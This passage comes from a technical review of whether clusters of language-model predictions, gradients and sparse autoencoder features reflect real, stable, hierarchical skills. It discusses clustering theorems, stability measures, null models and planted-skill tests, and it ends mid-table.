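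The closest comparison between larger models is by Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*. For Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, they averaged each model's activations over whole solutions to math problems and applied principal component analysis to the averages. This gave axes instead of clusters, and they interpreted each axis by reading the solutions at its two ends.

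The two models produced different axes from the same solutions. For both, one end of the main axis is symbolic calculus. The other end is conceptual reasoning about discrete mathematics, such as graphs, for Llama3-8B, and proofs about game strategies for Qwen2.5-3B. Kang and colleagues also point out that calculus is at the positive end for one model and the negative end for the other, but this difference is meaningless because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

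The comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the models come from different developers and learned from different data. The descriptions of the axes may also exaggerate the difference between the models, since they rely on the most extreme solutions. Correlating the scores of all solutions along each model's axes would show how similar the axes are.

Lippl and co-workers' activation clusters come from two larger models, Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, with 14 billion parameters each. Because the models are the same size, comparing their clusters shows how additional training for reasoning changes a model's operations, but not how size changes them. Rosser's gradient atoms come from a single model, Gemma-3 4B. Neither study compares a small and a large model from the same family, and there appears to be no such comparison of skill clusters above 1.4 billion parameters.

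## Whether the clusters form a stable hierarchy

Clusterings with different numbers of clusters may be levels of one tree, in which a coarse cluster such as "continuing a number sequence" divides into counting years, numbering list items and numbering pages. Each level would then be a correct list of skills at its own granularity, and researchers wouldn't have to decide whether a model has 400 skills or 500. *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg* (2008) recommends this view for clustering in general, arguing that because data can have structure at several scales, an algorithm should return an object that covers all of them instead of a single set of clusters.

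Describing the clusters as a tree is also a claim about the model, because for any two clusters in a tree, either one must contain the other or they must have no samples in common.

### Trees from any data

Some clustering algorithms return a tree whatever the data look like, even if the points are evenly spread. Agglomerative algorithms start with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. With 10,000 samples, they make 9,999 merges, and the record of these merges is a tree, called a *dendrogram*. Recursive algorithms work in the other direction, splitting the data into clusters and then splitting each cluster again.

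An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, shows that such a tree can look convincing. The experimenter recorded nearly 25 million activations from layer 20 while the model read documents from the Pile. K-means divided a random million of them into 64 clusters, and five further rounds of k-means each split every cluster in two, giving 2,048 clusters. The experimenter then assigned each remaining activation to the nearest of these final clusters.

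Parts of the tree make sense. A cluster of nouns first split into physical things and social or abstract ones, then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. But when the cluster of verbs split, forms of "to be" such as "is" and "was" ended up in both new clusters.

To measure how coherent the clusters were, the experimenter showed another language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other a decoy with one snippet from each of 20 clusters. The model picked out the real cluster about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was only about 79 percent for features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

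The comparison with SAE features favors the clusters. The judge saw the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature, chosen from about 161,000 candidates for a top-level cluster but only about 39 for an SAE feature. It therefore saw only the most typical members of each cluster, but perhaps half of all the examples of each feature. Accuracy was nearly perfect with 64 clusters and rose only slightly with more, so the score gives little reason to prefer one level to another.

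The experimenter also replaced the activation at the end of a prompt with one pointing toward the center of a chosen cluster. When the chosen cluster was one for the token "org" in Java import statements, the model went on to import packages whose names start with "org". This is some evidence that the cluster corresponds to something the model uses. But neither test is evidence about whether the clusters form a hierarchy, because every small cluster was made by splitting a larger one and so couldn't have contained parts of two larger clusters.

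### Nesting as a test

Nesting is informative when the algorithm computes the coarse and fine clusters independently. For the Qwen activations, the experimenter could run ordinary k-means twice from scratch, once with 64 clusters and once with 2,048. The containment score would measure how well the fine clusters fit inside the coarse ones. If the 64 clusters were equally large, the score expected by chance would be 1/64, or about 1.6 percent.

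A score far above chance still wouldn't prove there is a hierarchy, because both runs produce compact clusters, and a small compact region usually fits inside a large one wherever the boundaries fall. If the samples were spread evenly along a line, and two runs cut it into 64 and 2,048 equal pieces with unrelated starting points, the containment score would be about 0.99. For samples spread evenly over a square and divided into square cells, it would be 0.89, and in five dimensions it would be 0.40. The right baseline is therefore the score on structureless data of similar dimension, which can be much higher than the chance level of 1.6 percent.

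The Twitter study described earlier computed its levels independently, and they mostly nested. Without a comparison of this kind, though, it is hard to know how much of the nesting reflects a hierarchy.

A test should also check whether the same branches reappear when the researcher changes the seed, the samples or the similarity measure. *Scaling Self-Supervised Speech Models Uncovers Deep Linguistic Relationships* (2026) applies this kind of check to a tree of 49 languages built from the internal representations of speech models. The study randomly draws audio files for each language, with repeats allowed, averages their representations, and builds a tree from the averages. It repeats this many times and scores each branch by how often it reappears.

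Languages are easier to test than predictions because there are only 49 of them. A branch of 100 samples would rarely reappear exactly. If each sample had a 1 percent chance of landing elsewhere, all 100 would stay together in only 37 percent of runs, even if no other samples joined them. For skill clusters, it would be better to find the most similar branch in each new tree and record the overlap, which is the number of samples in both branches divided by the number in either.

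Nobody appears to have published either test for skill clusters. The closest evidence comes from Gordon and colleagues, who sorted tokens into ten broad categories by form and function. They report that the 510 clusters in Pythia-14M often subdivide these categories, "although not always". This compares computed clusters with human-defined categories, so it doesn't show that a coarser run of the algorithm would return the ten categories or similar ones.

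### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have studied which properties a clustering method can have, and their results favor trees in one respect. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method that returns a single set of clusters can satisfy these three conditions:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the clusters.
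- *Richness*: for every possible way of dividing the samples, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- *Consistency*: if samples in the same cluster move closer together and samples in different clusters move further apart, the clusters stay the same.

Four samples are enough to show that the conditions conflict, though each seems reasonable on its own. By richness, some set of distances makes the method put all four samples in one cluster. If we choose units so that the smallest of these distances is 1, consistency requires the method to return one cluster whenever all distances are at most 1.

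The method returns two pairs, {A, B} and {C, D}, for some other set of distances. Consistency means it still returns these pairs if we move the members of each pair closer together and the pairs further apart, until the distances are, say, 0.1 within a pair and 50 between pairs. Scale invariance means it still returns them if we then divide every distance by 50. But no distance is now greater than 1, so the method must also return a single cluster, which is a contradiction.

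These four samples have structure at two levels, and a method that ignores scale has no basis for choosing between them. In practice, researchers give up one of the conditions. QDG with 400 clusters lacks richness because it can never return 399, while a method that joins all samples closer than a fixed threshold is not scale-invariant. Both methods can still be useful, but the theorem means that some choice of granularity has to come from outside the data.

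Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, found that among methods that return a whole tree, with a height for each merge, exactly one satisfies three conditions related to Kleinberg's. The main condition is that when distances shrink, no two samples merge at a greater height than before. The other two relate the heights in the tree to the distances in the data.

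The method is *single linkage*, which defines the distance between two clusters as the distance between their closest members. Two samples therefore merge at the height

$$u(x,x')=\min_{x=x_0,\,x_1,\dots,x_k=x'}\ \max_i\ d(x_i,x_{i+1}).$$

Among all chains of samples from $x$ to $x'$, the method selects the one whose longest hop is shortest.

Single linkage is also stable. If no distance between two samples changes by more than $\epsilon$, no merge height changes by more than $\epsilon$. Carlsson and Mémoli show that two popular alternatives lack this property: average linkage, which uses the average distance between the members of two clusters, and complete linkage, which uses the greatest.

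A small shift in one point can change the merge heights much more under complete linkage than under single linkage. For example, suppose points a, b and c lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2.01. Complete linkage merges a and b at height 1, and c joins them at 2.01. If b moves to 1.02, it is closer to c than to a, so b and c merge first and a joins them at 2.01. The shift of 0.02 raises the height at which a and b are first in the same cluster from 1 to 2.01 under complete linkage, but only from 1 to 1.02 under single linkage.

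Even with single linkage, {b, c} replaces the branch {a, b}. The guarantee covers the heights at which clusters merge, and {a, b} existed only between heights 1 and 1.01. A branch that spans more than $2\epsilon$ of height is certain to return, because its members merge at most $\epsilon$ higher and outsiders join at most $\epsilon$ lower. A researcher who knows how much the similarities change between runs could use this rule to separate branches that must return from those that might not.

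### The cost of single linkage

Single linkage is a poor choice for samples that use several skills, because it can connect two clusters through a few samples in between. Suppose two skills have perpendicular gradients and nine samples mix them in different proportions, with their gradients spaced 9 degrees apart. Single linkage joins the two skills at a height of 9 degrees, although the skills' own gradients are 90 degrees apart. If ordinary samples of either skill are 20 degrees from their nearest neighbors, the skills merge before either skill's cluster contains all its samples.

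It makes no difference if the nine samples are rare. Carlsson and Mémoli prove that, as the number of samples grows, the single-linkage tree converges to one that reflects where samples can occur, regardless of how often they occur there. A thin bridge between two dense groups therefore connects them as fully as a thick one. If most tokens in natural text are polygenic, as the measurements on the Pythia models suggest, such bridges should be widespread.

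Practitioners tend to use average or complete linkage, even though there seems to be agreement, as Carlsson and Mémoli note elsewhere, that single linkage has the best theoretical properties. HDBSCAN, which Kangaslahti and co-workers used on loss curves, is a compromise. It applies single linkage after increasing the distances in sparse regions, so clusters connected only by a thin chain of points merge at greater heights. On a fixed set of samples, the stability guarantee for heights still holds, because the adjusted distances change by no more than the original ones. HDBSCAN then discards small branches and selects clusters from the tree, and these steps have no such guarantee.

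The theorems show that there is a stable way to compute a tree, but they don't show whether the tree describes skills. Single linkage would also return a tree with the same stability guarantee for an evenly spread cloud of points.

### Sparse autoencoders of different sizes

Researchers have tested nesting much more thoroughly with SAE features than with skill clusters. They train an SAE of each dictionary size separately, so nothing forces the features to nest.

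Some broad features split into narrower ones in larger dictionaries, as every broad feature would if larger dictionaries only refined smaller ones. In one well-known case, a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether such *feature splitting* accounts for all the extra features in a larger SAE. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, then inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call *stitching*. If adding a feature makes the smaller SAE reproduce the model's activations more accurately, the feature contributes new information. If accuracy falls, the smaller SAE already represents that information, and the reconstruction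 now includes it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues treated a feature as new if its direction had a cosine of less than 0.7 with every feature in the smaller SAE, a rule that predicted the effect on accuracy fairly well. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE (43 percent) were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure" and has a cosine of only about 0.3 with its closest counterparts in the smaller SAE.

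Chance differences between training runs don't explain this. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, only 6 percent of the features lacked a counterpart. Adding all the new features to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10 percent, roughly half the improvement from switching to the SAE with 1,536 features.

New features alone wouldn't rule out a tree, since they could be branches that the smaller SAE had no room for. Some of the other features are a bigger problem because they closely resemble several features in the smaller SAE, so they appear to combine features instead of subdividing one.

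Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each color and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A dictionary with nine can have one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single feature. SAE training favors such combined features because it penalizes having many features active at once. But "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square", and each node in a tree can have only one parent.

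The researchers looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a *meta-SAE*, on the features of the first. It describes each of 49,152 features from a GPT-2 dictionary as a sum of about four *meta-features* on average, drawn from a dictionary of 2,304. For example, the feature for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

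These sums account for 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5 percent of an unrelated direction, so the meta-SAE has clearly found some structure. However, a trained dictionary would do better than a random one even on random data. The remaining 45 percent could be further parts or something specific to each feature.

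A feature can also often be identified from its meta-features. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's active meta-features and asked it to choose the matching feature description from five. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 features, while guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The meta-features also closely resemble the features of an ordinary SAE with a similar number of entries, which suggests that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of features found in small ones.

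If each active meta-feature counts as a parent, the average feature has four parents, which is hard to reconcile with a tree. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. When they used single features to recognize known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets.

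### Why dictionaries hide hierarchies

A language model could still represent a hierarchy that SAEs fail to show. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) proves that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is active. But specific concepts depend on general ones in this way. Every labrador is a dog, so a labrador feature would be active only when the dog feature was.

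The reason is the penalty on activity. Suppose the model represents "dog" and "labrador" as perpendicular directions, and text about a labrador activates both with strength 1. An SAE with one feature for each direction has a penalty of 2. A single feature that points halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a strength of $\sqrt 2$, so the penalty is only about 1.41. The SAE can reduce the penalty by using this combined feature for labradors and keeping the dog feature for other dogs, without adding features or losing accuracy.

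Researchers call this *absorption*, because the specific feature takes over part of what the general one covers. This leaves strange gaps in the general feature. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because another feature already covers that word. In feature splitting, the general feature disappears and only specific ones remain. Both changes replace a parent category and its children with categories that never occur together.

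Independent concepts are more stable than hierarchical ones. "Blue" and "square" each occur without the other, so the SAE can merge them for blue squares only by adding a feature. They become unstable only when the dictionary has room for extra features, whereas a hierarchy is unstable even in a small dictionary.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations for English web text. No pair among the 3,700 sufficiently active features violated it. Some pairs did violate it when the same SAE was applied to French or German Wikipedia or to code, and the violations tended to be hierarchical. One feature, which marks French loan words in English, was active on so much French text that it was on whenever a feature for words like "as" was on. The two features looked like parent and child in French but not in English, so the relation between two fixed features can depend on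 the samples.

The theory also implies that splitting has no natural end. In a wide enough dictionary, one optimal solution gives every data point its own feature. Fewer features suffice if many points lie in the same direction from a common center, but real activations are probably too varied for this to reduce the number much. Adding features would then keep producing finer categories, whether or not the model distinguishes them.

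Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, that they apply to an idealized SAE, and that he tested them only on pairs and subsets of features. Even so, the conditions make it risky to infer from split features that a model has no hierarchy.

Skill clustering has no penalty on activity, so the proof doesn't apply. But within a single run, giving each sample only one label has a similar effect. If predictions of the next year get their own cluster, they are no longer in the cluster for number sequences, so a general skill and its special case can't both appear in full. This is another reason to compare separate runs at different granularities instead of looking for a hierarchy among the clusters from one run.

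### Skills with several parents

Michaud and colleagues treat the quanta as independent in their theory, but they suggest it might be better to think of them as part of a "hierarchical dependency graph", where one skill can require several others. If every sample that uses a skill also uses its prerequisites, that skill's samples belong to the groups for all of its prerequisites. Those coarser groups then partly overlap, which can't happen in a tree.

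Closing a quotation in code, for example, plausibly draws on one skill for matching quotation marks and another for handling code. Suppose we have 100 samples in which the model closes a quotation in prose, 100 in which it closes one in code, and 100 that involve other code. Suppose also that the gradients for quotations in prose are perpendicular to those for other code, and that the gradients for quotations in code lie halfway between.

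With three clusters, the algorithm separates the three groups every time. With two, it has to put quotations in code either with the other quotations or with the other code. Both solutions fit equally well, so a slight change in the samples or the similarity measure can determine which one it returns. Two runs that return different solutions have an ARI of only 0.10, barely above chance, although only a third of the samples switch clusters.

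The coarse clustering is therefore less stable than the fine one, whereas with word vectors, agreement between runs fell as the number of clusters rose. The example also shows why nesting isn't enough to show a stable hierarchy. The three clusters fit perfectly inside both versions of the two-cluster grouping, so the containment score is 1 each time and a single pair of runs would look like a flawless hierarchy, even though the two versions contradict each other.

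One cluster in Pythia-14M could behave this way. It contains full stops at the end of mathematical statements, so it fits under both punctuation and mathematics. Gordon and colleagues also found networks of linked clusters for HTML markup and for blocks of code. These networks are more like graphs than trees, but a link between two clusters doesn't show that one skill depends on the other.

Repeated runs could help distinguish shared skills from a lack of structure. If a group has two parents, the same two competing branches should recur across runs, and the same samples should switch between them. If the samples vary continuously, the boundaries could fall almost anywhere, and no pair of branches should dominate.

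*CRAFT* (2026) uses a similar signal when it builds a tree of the capabilities that a set of test prompts requires. A language model describes the capability behind each grading criterion, groups the descriptions under more general labels, and assigns every group to exactly one parent. To check the labels, another model repeatedly assigns a sample of the groups to parents. If some groups get different parents on different runs, *CRAFT* treats those parents as overlapping and revises them until the assignments are stable.

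Revising the labels until a capability stops flipping between parents is sensible when the labels are badly worded. But if the capability really has two parents, the revisions hide one of them, and the finished tree is stable partly because the labels were revised.

Researchers know the skills involved in the three-digit addition task, and those skills don't form a tree. A tree that divides the digits by position first has to list carrying twice, under tens and under hundreds. If it divides them by carrying first, it has to list tens and hundreds twice each.

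## Tests of whether clusters are found or imposed

For the addition task, researchers could check the clusters against known skills. The skills in ordinary text aren't known in advance, so researchers need other evidence that an algorithm found groups in the model's predictions rather than dividing predictions that vary smoothly.

### What "found" could mean

A cluster could count as found in at least four senses:

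- *Separated*: few samples lie between the cluster and its neighbors.
- *Reproducible*: the cluster returns with another seed, other samples or another defensible setting.
- *Predictive*: the cluster tells a researcher something about samples that played no part in forming it.
- *Causally distinct*: the model relies on some part of itself for these samples and much less for others, so disabling that part harms them in particular.

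A cluster can meet one of these standards and fail another. Sorting samples by their correct token gives the same groups every time, but the model may use one mechanism for both "he" and "she". Carrying is plausibly a distinct mechanism in the addition model, yet clustering whole loss curves doesn't separate it.

Researchers also disagree about which standard matters. The quantization hypothesis makes the strongest claim, that quanta are real units that a model has or hasn't learned. If so, clusters should be causally distinct, and different sound methods should produce the same clusters.

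Because the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend on the random seed, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating them as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. On this view, two different lists of features don't contradict each other. But Paulo and Belrose point out that some researchers hope to list all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie, which presupposes one correct list.

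The statistician Christian Hennig argues that which clusters are true depends on the purpose of the clustering. Someone selecting training data may want groups of samples that improve together, while someone studying mechanisms wants groups that rely on the same parameters. These groups could differ within the same model. Under this view, a clustering is still unacceptable if it fails at the purpose its author chose.

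### Stable clusters in data without groups

Most of the evidence on skill clusters concerns reproducibility, which is the easiest of the four to measure. It is also easy to achieve when the data contain no groups. Suppose we draw 10,000 points uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and run k-means with two clusters. The split always falls near the middle. The splits from two separate draws differ on average by about 0.3 percent of the interval's length, so the two clusterings have an ARI of about 0.99.

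On data drawn uniformly from a square, k-means with two clusters can split the data in half vertically or horizontally. The two solutions are equally good, so chance differences between draws decide which one it returns. Two vertical splits agree almost perfectly, but a vertical and a horizontal split have an ARI of about 0. If each occurs half the time, the average ARI between draws is about 0.5. Only the interval gives a stable result, although neither the interval nor the square contains any groups.

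Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, explain the difference. For an algorithm $A$ and a distribution of data $P$, they define

$$\text{stab}(A,P)=\limsup_{m\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}\big[d_P(A(S_1),A(S_2))\big],$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are independent draws of $m$ samples, and $d_P$ is the probability that the two clusterings disagree about whether a random pair belongs together. Despite the name, higher values mean less stability. The algorithm is stable if the value is zero.

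Some clustering algorithms minimize a measure of error, as k-means does with squared distances. With enough data, such an algorithm comes close to the lowest possible error. If only one clustering achieves that error, every run ends up near it and the runs agree. If the data have a symmetry that turns one best clustering into a different one, as a quarter turn can for data spread evenly over a square, both are equally likely and the runs disagree. For large samples, stability therefore depends on whether there is a single best clustering, which may be unrelated to the number of groups.

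In one of their examples, the data have two groups, one spread evenly from 0 to 4 and the other from 12 to 16. With three clusters, k-means has to split one group. Centers at 2, 13 and 15 are exactly as good as centers at 1, 3 and 14, so the result is unstable. But if the right-hand group contains slightly more of the data, splitting it is better, and with enough samples k-means splits it every time. The three clusters are then stable, even though one boundary runs through a uniform group.

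Text is unlikely to have exact symmetries, so almost any number of skill clusters could be stable given unlimited samples and an algorithm that always finds the best solution. QDG's use of spectral clustering doesn't avoid this problem, because Ben-David and colleagues prove similar results for two versions of spectral clustering.

### What stability can still rule out

Real studies have limited samples and imperfect algorithms, so instability is more informative in practice than these theorems imply. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) show that the amount of data in a narrow band around the cluster boundaries limits how unstable a clustering can be, so clusters with little data between them are stable. However, stable clusters don't always have little data between them. The paper also shows that any guarantee linking stability in a finite sample to stability in the limit of infinite data requires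 strong assumptions about the data.

Von Luxburg's later overview, *Clustering stability* (2010), keeps a limited role for stability. She thinks it is clear that researchers should discard completely unstable solutions, but not that the most stable of several solutions is the best. For instance, if two runs of QDG with 800 clusters agreed barely more than chance, nobody should interpret the individual clusters as skills. That result would rule out the list of 800 clusters, but it would not show that the model has no skills. A coarse clustering can be unstable even when there are three clear groups, for example because of quotations in code.

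The result also depends on how much the researcher changes between runs. Von Luxburg warns that a large change can destroy real structure, while a small one makes stability trivial. Restarting k-means on the same table of similarities is a small change, so one should expect at least high agreement between restarts.

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) proposes a way to detect when there are too few clusters, which stability alone can't do. Under its criterion, a good clustering is stable and none of its clusters has a stable partition of its own. This would catch a stable cluster that contains two skills. Taken literally, though, the rule never stops splitting data spread uniformly over an interval when samples are unlimited, because the cut in the middle is stable and each half is another uniform interval that can be cut the same way.

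### Stability without separation

*JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) reports clusters that are stable but poorly separated. The researchers used the right and wrong answers of 112 language models on ten benchmarks to place every question in a shared space, where questions that require similar abilities point in similar directions from the origin. They then applied k-means to the directions of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. The resulting clusters are related to skill clusters, but they group whole questions by the abilities of many models, while skill clusters group one model's predictions.

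The researchers varied the number of clusters from 37 to 87 and ran each setting with ten seeds. The scores barely changed between seeds. Agreement with the human-defined subjects stayed moderate, with a normalized mutual information of about 0.4 at 57 clusters, where 1 is a perfect match.

The *silhouette scores*, however, were low throughout. For a sample whose average distance is $a$ to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ to the members of the nearest other cluster, the silhouette is

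$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A sample's silhouette score is close to 1 when its own cluster is much nearer than any other, and about 0 when two clusters are equally near. Yao and colleagues conclude that the clustering is stable but the abilities overlap instead of forming sharply separated groups.

The small error bars are weaker evidence for stability than they seem, because they describe the silhouettes and three measures of agreement with the MMLU subjects, not agreement between seeds. Two runs can match the subjects equally well while grouping many questions differently. Computing the ARI between each pair of the ten runs would show whether the same questions stay together.

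Silhouettes can be high when there are no real groups and low when there are. Cutting the uniform interval in half gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, although there is no gap at the cut. In the 1,000-dimensional toy model of QDG's gradients, two points from the same subtask have an average cosine of 0.2, and unrelated points have a cosine near 0. After normalization, the typical distance is 1.26 within a subtask and 1.41 between unrelated points, so the silhouette is only about 0.1, even though the subtasks are easy to tell apart. The low scores for the MMLU questions are therefore compatible with real groups. Interpreting them would require comparing them with the silhouettes of similar data without groups.

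### Null models that keep the correct token

In a *null model* test, the researcher builds data without the structure in question, runs the same procedure on it, and checks whether the real data score higher. Von Luxburg describes a version for clustering in which researchers shuffle each column of the data separately, which keeps the values in each column but destroys the relationships between columns. She also shows that the comparison is necessary because instability rises with the number of clusters even for points spread uniformly over a square, which form no groups. A similar rise in real data is therefore weak evidence of how many groups there are.

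For skill clusters, shuffling a column across all samples would make the test too easy. If a model responds differently on average to commas and to the word "the", real data would have more structure than the shuffled data even if the model made no finer distinctions. The null model should keep the differences between tokens and remove only the structure within each token. For susceptibilities, a researcher could build it as follows:

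1. Collect all samples with the same correct token, such as an opening parenthesis.
2. Compute the average susceptibility of each component for these samples, and the correlations between components.
3. Draw the same number of artificial samples from a bell-shaped distribution with those averages, variances and correlations.
4. Repeat this for every token, then cluster the artificial samples with the original settings.

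The null data should keep the correlations between components because a single pattern across components accounts for most of the variance in Pythia-14M. Shuffling each component separately would remove that pattern, and the real data could then appear more clustered than the null data even if it contained no groups. Rare tokens don't have enough samples to estimate all the correlations, so the researcher would have to pool those tokens.

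If a cluster also appears in the artificial data, the token averages are enough to explain it. This could be true of clusters with several correct tokens, such as the cluster of "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject that Gordon and colleagues found. If the null model also groups these words, the language model responds to them similarly on average, but the cluster is not evidence of distinctions between contexts.

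The null model can't easily explain why one token splits into several clusters by function. Gordon and colleagues report that an opening parenthesis falls into one cluster in function calls and another in multiple-choice lists, and that dollar signs that begin a LaTeX formula are in a separate cluster from those that end one. These splits are among their best evidence that the clusters reflect more than which token appears.

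The source of the text could also explain the clusters, since the samples come in equal numbers from 13 parts of the Pile, including code, legal documents and computer-generated math problems. If function calls come mostly from one source and multiple-choice lists from another, the model may be responding to the type of document. A stricter null model would hold both the token and the source fixed. The distinction between opening and closing dollar signs should pass this test more easily, because every formula written with dollar signs has both in the same document.

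No standard null model exists for clustering stability. Von Luxburg says that researchers haven't studied the available corrections in enough detail and that, in her experience, these often make no difference. Before using a null model for skill clusters, researchers should therefore check that it can distinguish artificial data with groups from artificial data without them.

### Predicting new samples

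A clustering should also apply to samples that the algorithm hasn't seen. *Prediction strength* measures this by splitting the samples into two halves, clustering each half separately, and then assigning the second half's samples to the first half's clusters. The score for each second-half cluster is the share of its sample pairs that fall in the same first-half cluster. This is the containment score calculated for one cluster at a time, with independently drawn samples.

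Suppose a cluster in the second half has 20 samples, and the clusters from the first half divide them into groups of 15 and 5. Of the 190 pairs of samples, 115 stay together (105 in the larger group and 10 in the smaller), which gives a score of 0.61. The usual summary is the lowest score of any cluster. With 400 clusters, a single rare skill with too few samples could determine it, so reporting all 400 scores would be more useful.

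QDG has no cluster centers in the space of the original gradients, so the researcher would have to assign a new sample by its average similarity to the members of each cluster. The only new requirement would be the gradients of the new samples.

A high prediction strength rules out clusters that exist only because of the particular samples drawn. It doesn't rule out arbitrary boundaries that are repeatable, since splitting the uniform interval in half also gives a prediction strength of about 0.99. Showing more than repeatability would require the clusters to predict something the algorithm didn't use, such as when the model learned each sample during training.

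Checking whether training on some members of a cluster improves the others seems like a natural choice, but for QDG it is partly circular. As *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* shows for gradient descent, one small update with average gradient $g$ changes the loss on sample $x$ by approximately

$$\Delta L_x \approx -\eta\,\langle g_x, g\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_x$ is the sample's own gradient. If a group's average gradient drives the update, the samples with the most similar gradients improve most, apart from differences in gradient length. QDG selected the group for that similarity, so the improvement after one small step confirms little beyond the selection. The test becomes more informative after many steps, when the gradients have changed, or for clusters based on another signal.

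### Recovering planted skills

Before interpreting clusters from a model whose skills are unknown, researchers can test whether the procedure finds skills they planted. For QDG, they can compare the members of each cluster with the 500 known subtasks of the parity problem, separately for common and rare subtasks so that a few common ones don't dominate the score.

That problem is probably easier than text because it assigns each sample a single subtask. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) introduces a harder version, *hierarchical sparse parity*, which arranges parity problems in a tree. A task's target is 0 if its parent's answer and its own parity are both 1, and 1 otherwise.

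In one experiment, each of 32 tasks combines a private parity with one that all the tasks share. The loss on one of these tasks first falls to half a bit, stays there, and later drops to nearly zero. If the private parity is 0, the target must be 1, so a network that has learned only this parity can answer half the samples. On the other half, the two answers are equally likely and the loss is one bit per sample, so the average is half a bit. The final drop comes when the network learns the shared parity.

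These samples are polygenic by construction and their ingredients are known, so they would be a good test of how QDG handles polygenic samples. It could group them by task, or put all 32 tasks together because they share a parity. An ARI computed against the 32 task labels would give the second result a low score, even though it reflects a real shared computation. A fair test would score the clusters against both groupings.

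The same work shows that the units a network learns depend on the data, even when the tasks stay the same. When questions about the child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as questions about their parents, the network learned the parents first. When they were five times as frequent, it learned most of the children first, which is more consistent with direct shortcuts than with reusing the parent's answer. A planted hierarchy therefore describes the researcher's way of solving the tasks, and the network may solve them differently.

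These results don't test whether language models consist of discrete skills. The theory assumes that a network has either acquired a unit or not and that a sample either needs it or doesn't, and the parity tasks consist of such units. The researchers also study a more natural task, in which a transformer, the type of network behind language models, converts numerals into English number names. They recover candidate units from saved checkpoints, and a model built from these units reproduces much of the transformer's behavior. This is a stronger test than naming clusters, because an incomplete list of units should reproduce the behavior poorly. But number names follow compact rules, so they are a favorable case for discrete units.

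Planting a skill in a real language model would be a useful intermediate step. A researcher could fine-tune a small model on an invented rule, such as a nonsense word that reverses the order of the next two words, and mix samples that require the rule into ordinary text. If those samples don't form a cluster even though the model has clearly learned the rule, a missing cluster isn't evidence that a model lacks a skill.

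### Agreement with sparse autoencoder features

If two different methods find the same groups, the groups are probably not an artifact of either algorithm. Gordon and colleagues found 510 susceptibility clusters, and 259 of them (50.8 percent) have a matching sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. They took the features from Pythia-70M because no trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M.

The test used sparse autoencoders from three layers, with 32,768 features each. It examined up to 30 samples from a cluster, using the text within 30 tokens on either side of the correct token. A feature counted as unusually active if its activation at the correct token was at least 0.1 and reached the 90th percentile of its activations in that text. To match the cluster, a feature had to be unusually active in at least 80 percent of the samples.

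To check that a feature wasn't active everywhere, the researchers measured how often it was unusually active in samples from 20 other randomly chosen clusters. Almost all of these baseline rates were below 5 percent. For a cluster of "True" and "False" answers to math problems, the matching feature was unusually active in 90 percent of the samples, compared with a baseline of 0.2 percent. For opening parentheses after function names in algebra problems, the figures were 93.3 and 4.3 percent.

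A feature with a baseline of 4.3 percent could still respond to every sample in about 22 of the 509 other clusters, so the low figure doesn't show that the feature is specific to one cluster. The rule requires a feature to cover the cluster, but the cluster doesn't have to cover most of what the feature responds to. Several clusters can also match the same feature.

Gordon and colleagues caution against overinterpreting the match rate, because each sample has at most one cluster label but usually several active SAE features. They regard the result as evidence of consistency between the methods, not of a one-to-one correspondence.

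The baselines also don't rule out features that only detect a token, because most other clusters contain different tokens. Researchers could check for this by calculating the match rate of random groups of samples with the same correct tokens as the real clusters. If it were also about 50 percent, the two methods would agree on tokens without necessarily agreeing on skills.

### Atomic features

Agreement between SAEs is also the main evidence for another theory of discrete units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model represents every text as a sum of a few features from a very large fixed set. They prove that if these features occur in enough different combinations, any smaller set that describes every text exactly must use at least twice as many features for some texts.

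Peng and colleagues prove that if atomic features exist, then under suitable conditions larger SAEs should recover more of the same list of features, starting with the most common. The theorem doesn't show that atomic features exist. Its result resembles the quantization hypothesis, in which larger models learn more of the same quanta. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from the theorem and test them on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features.

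| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
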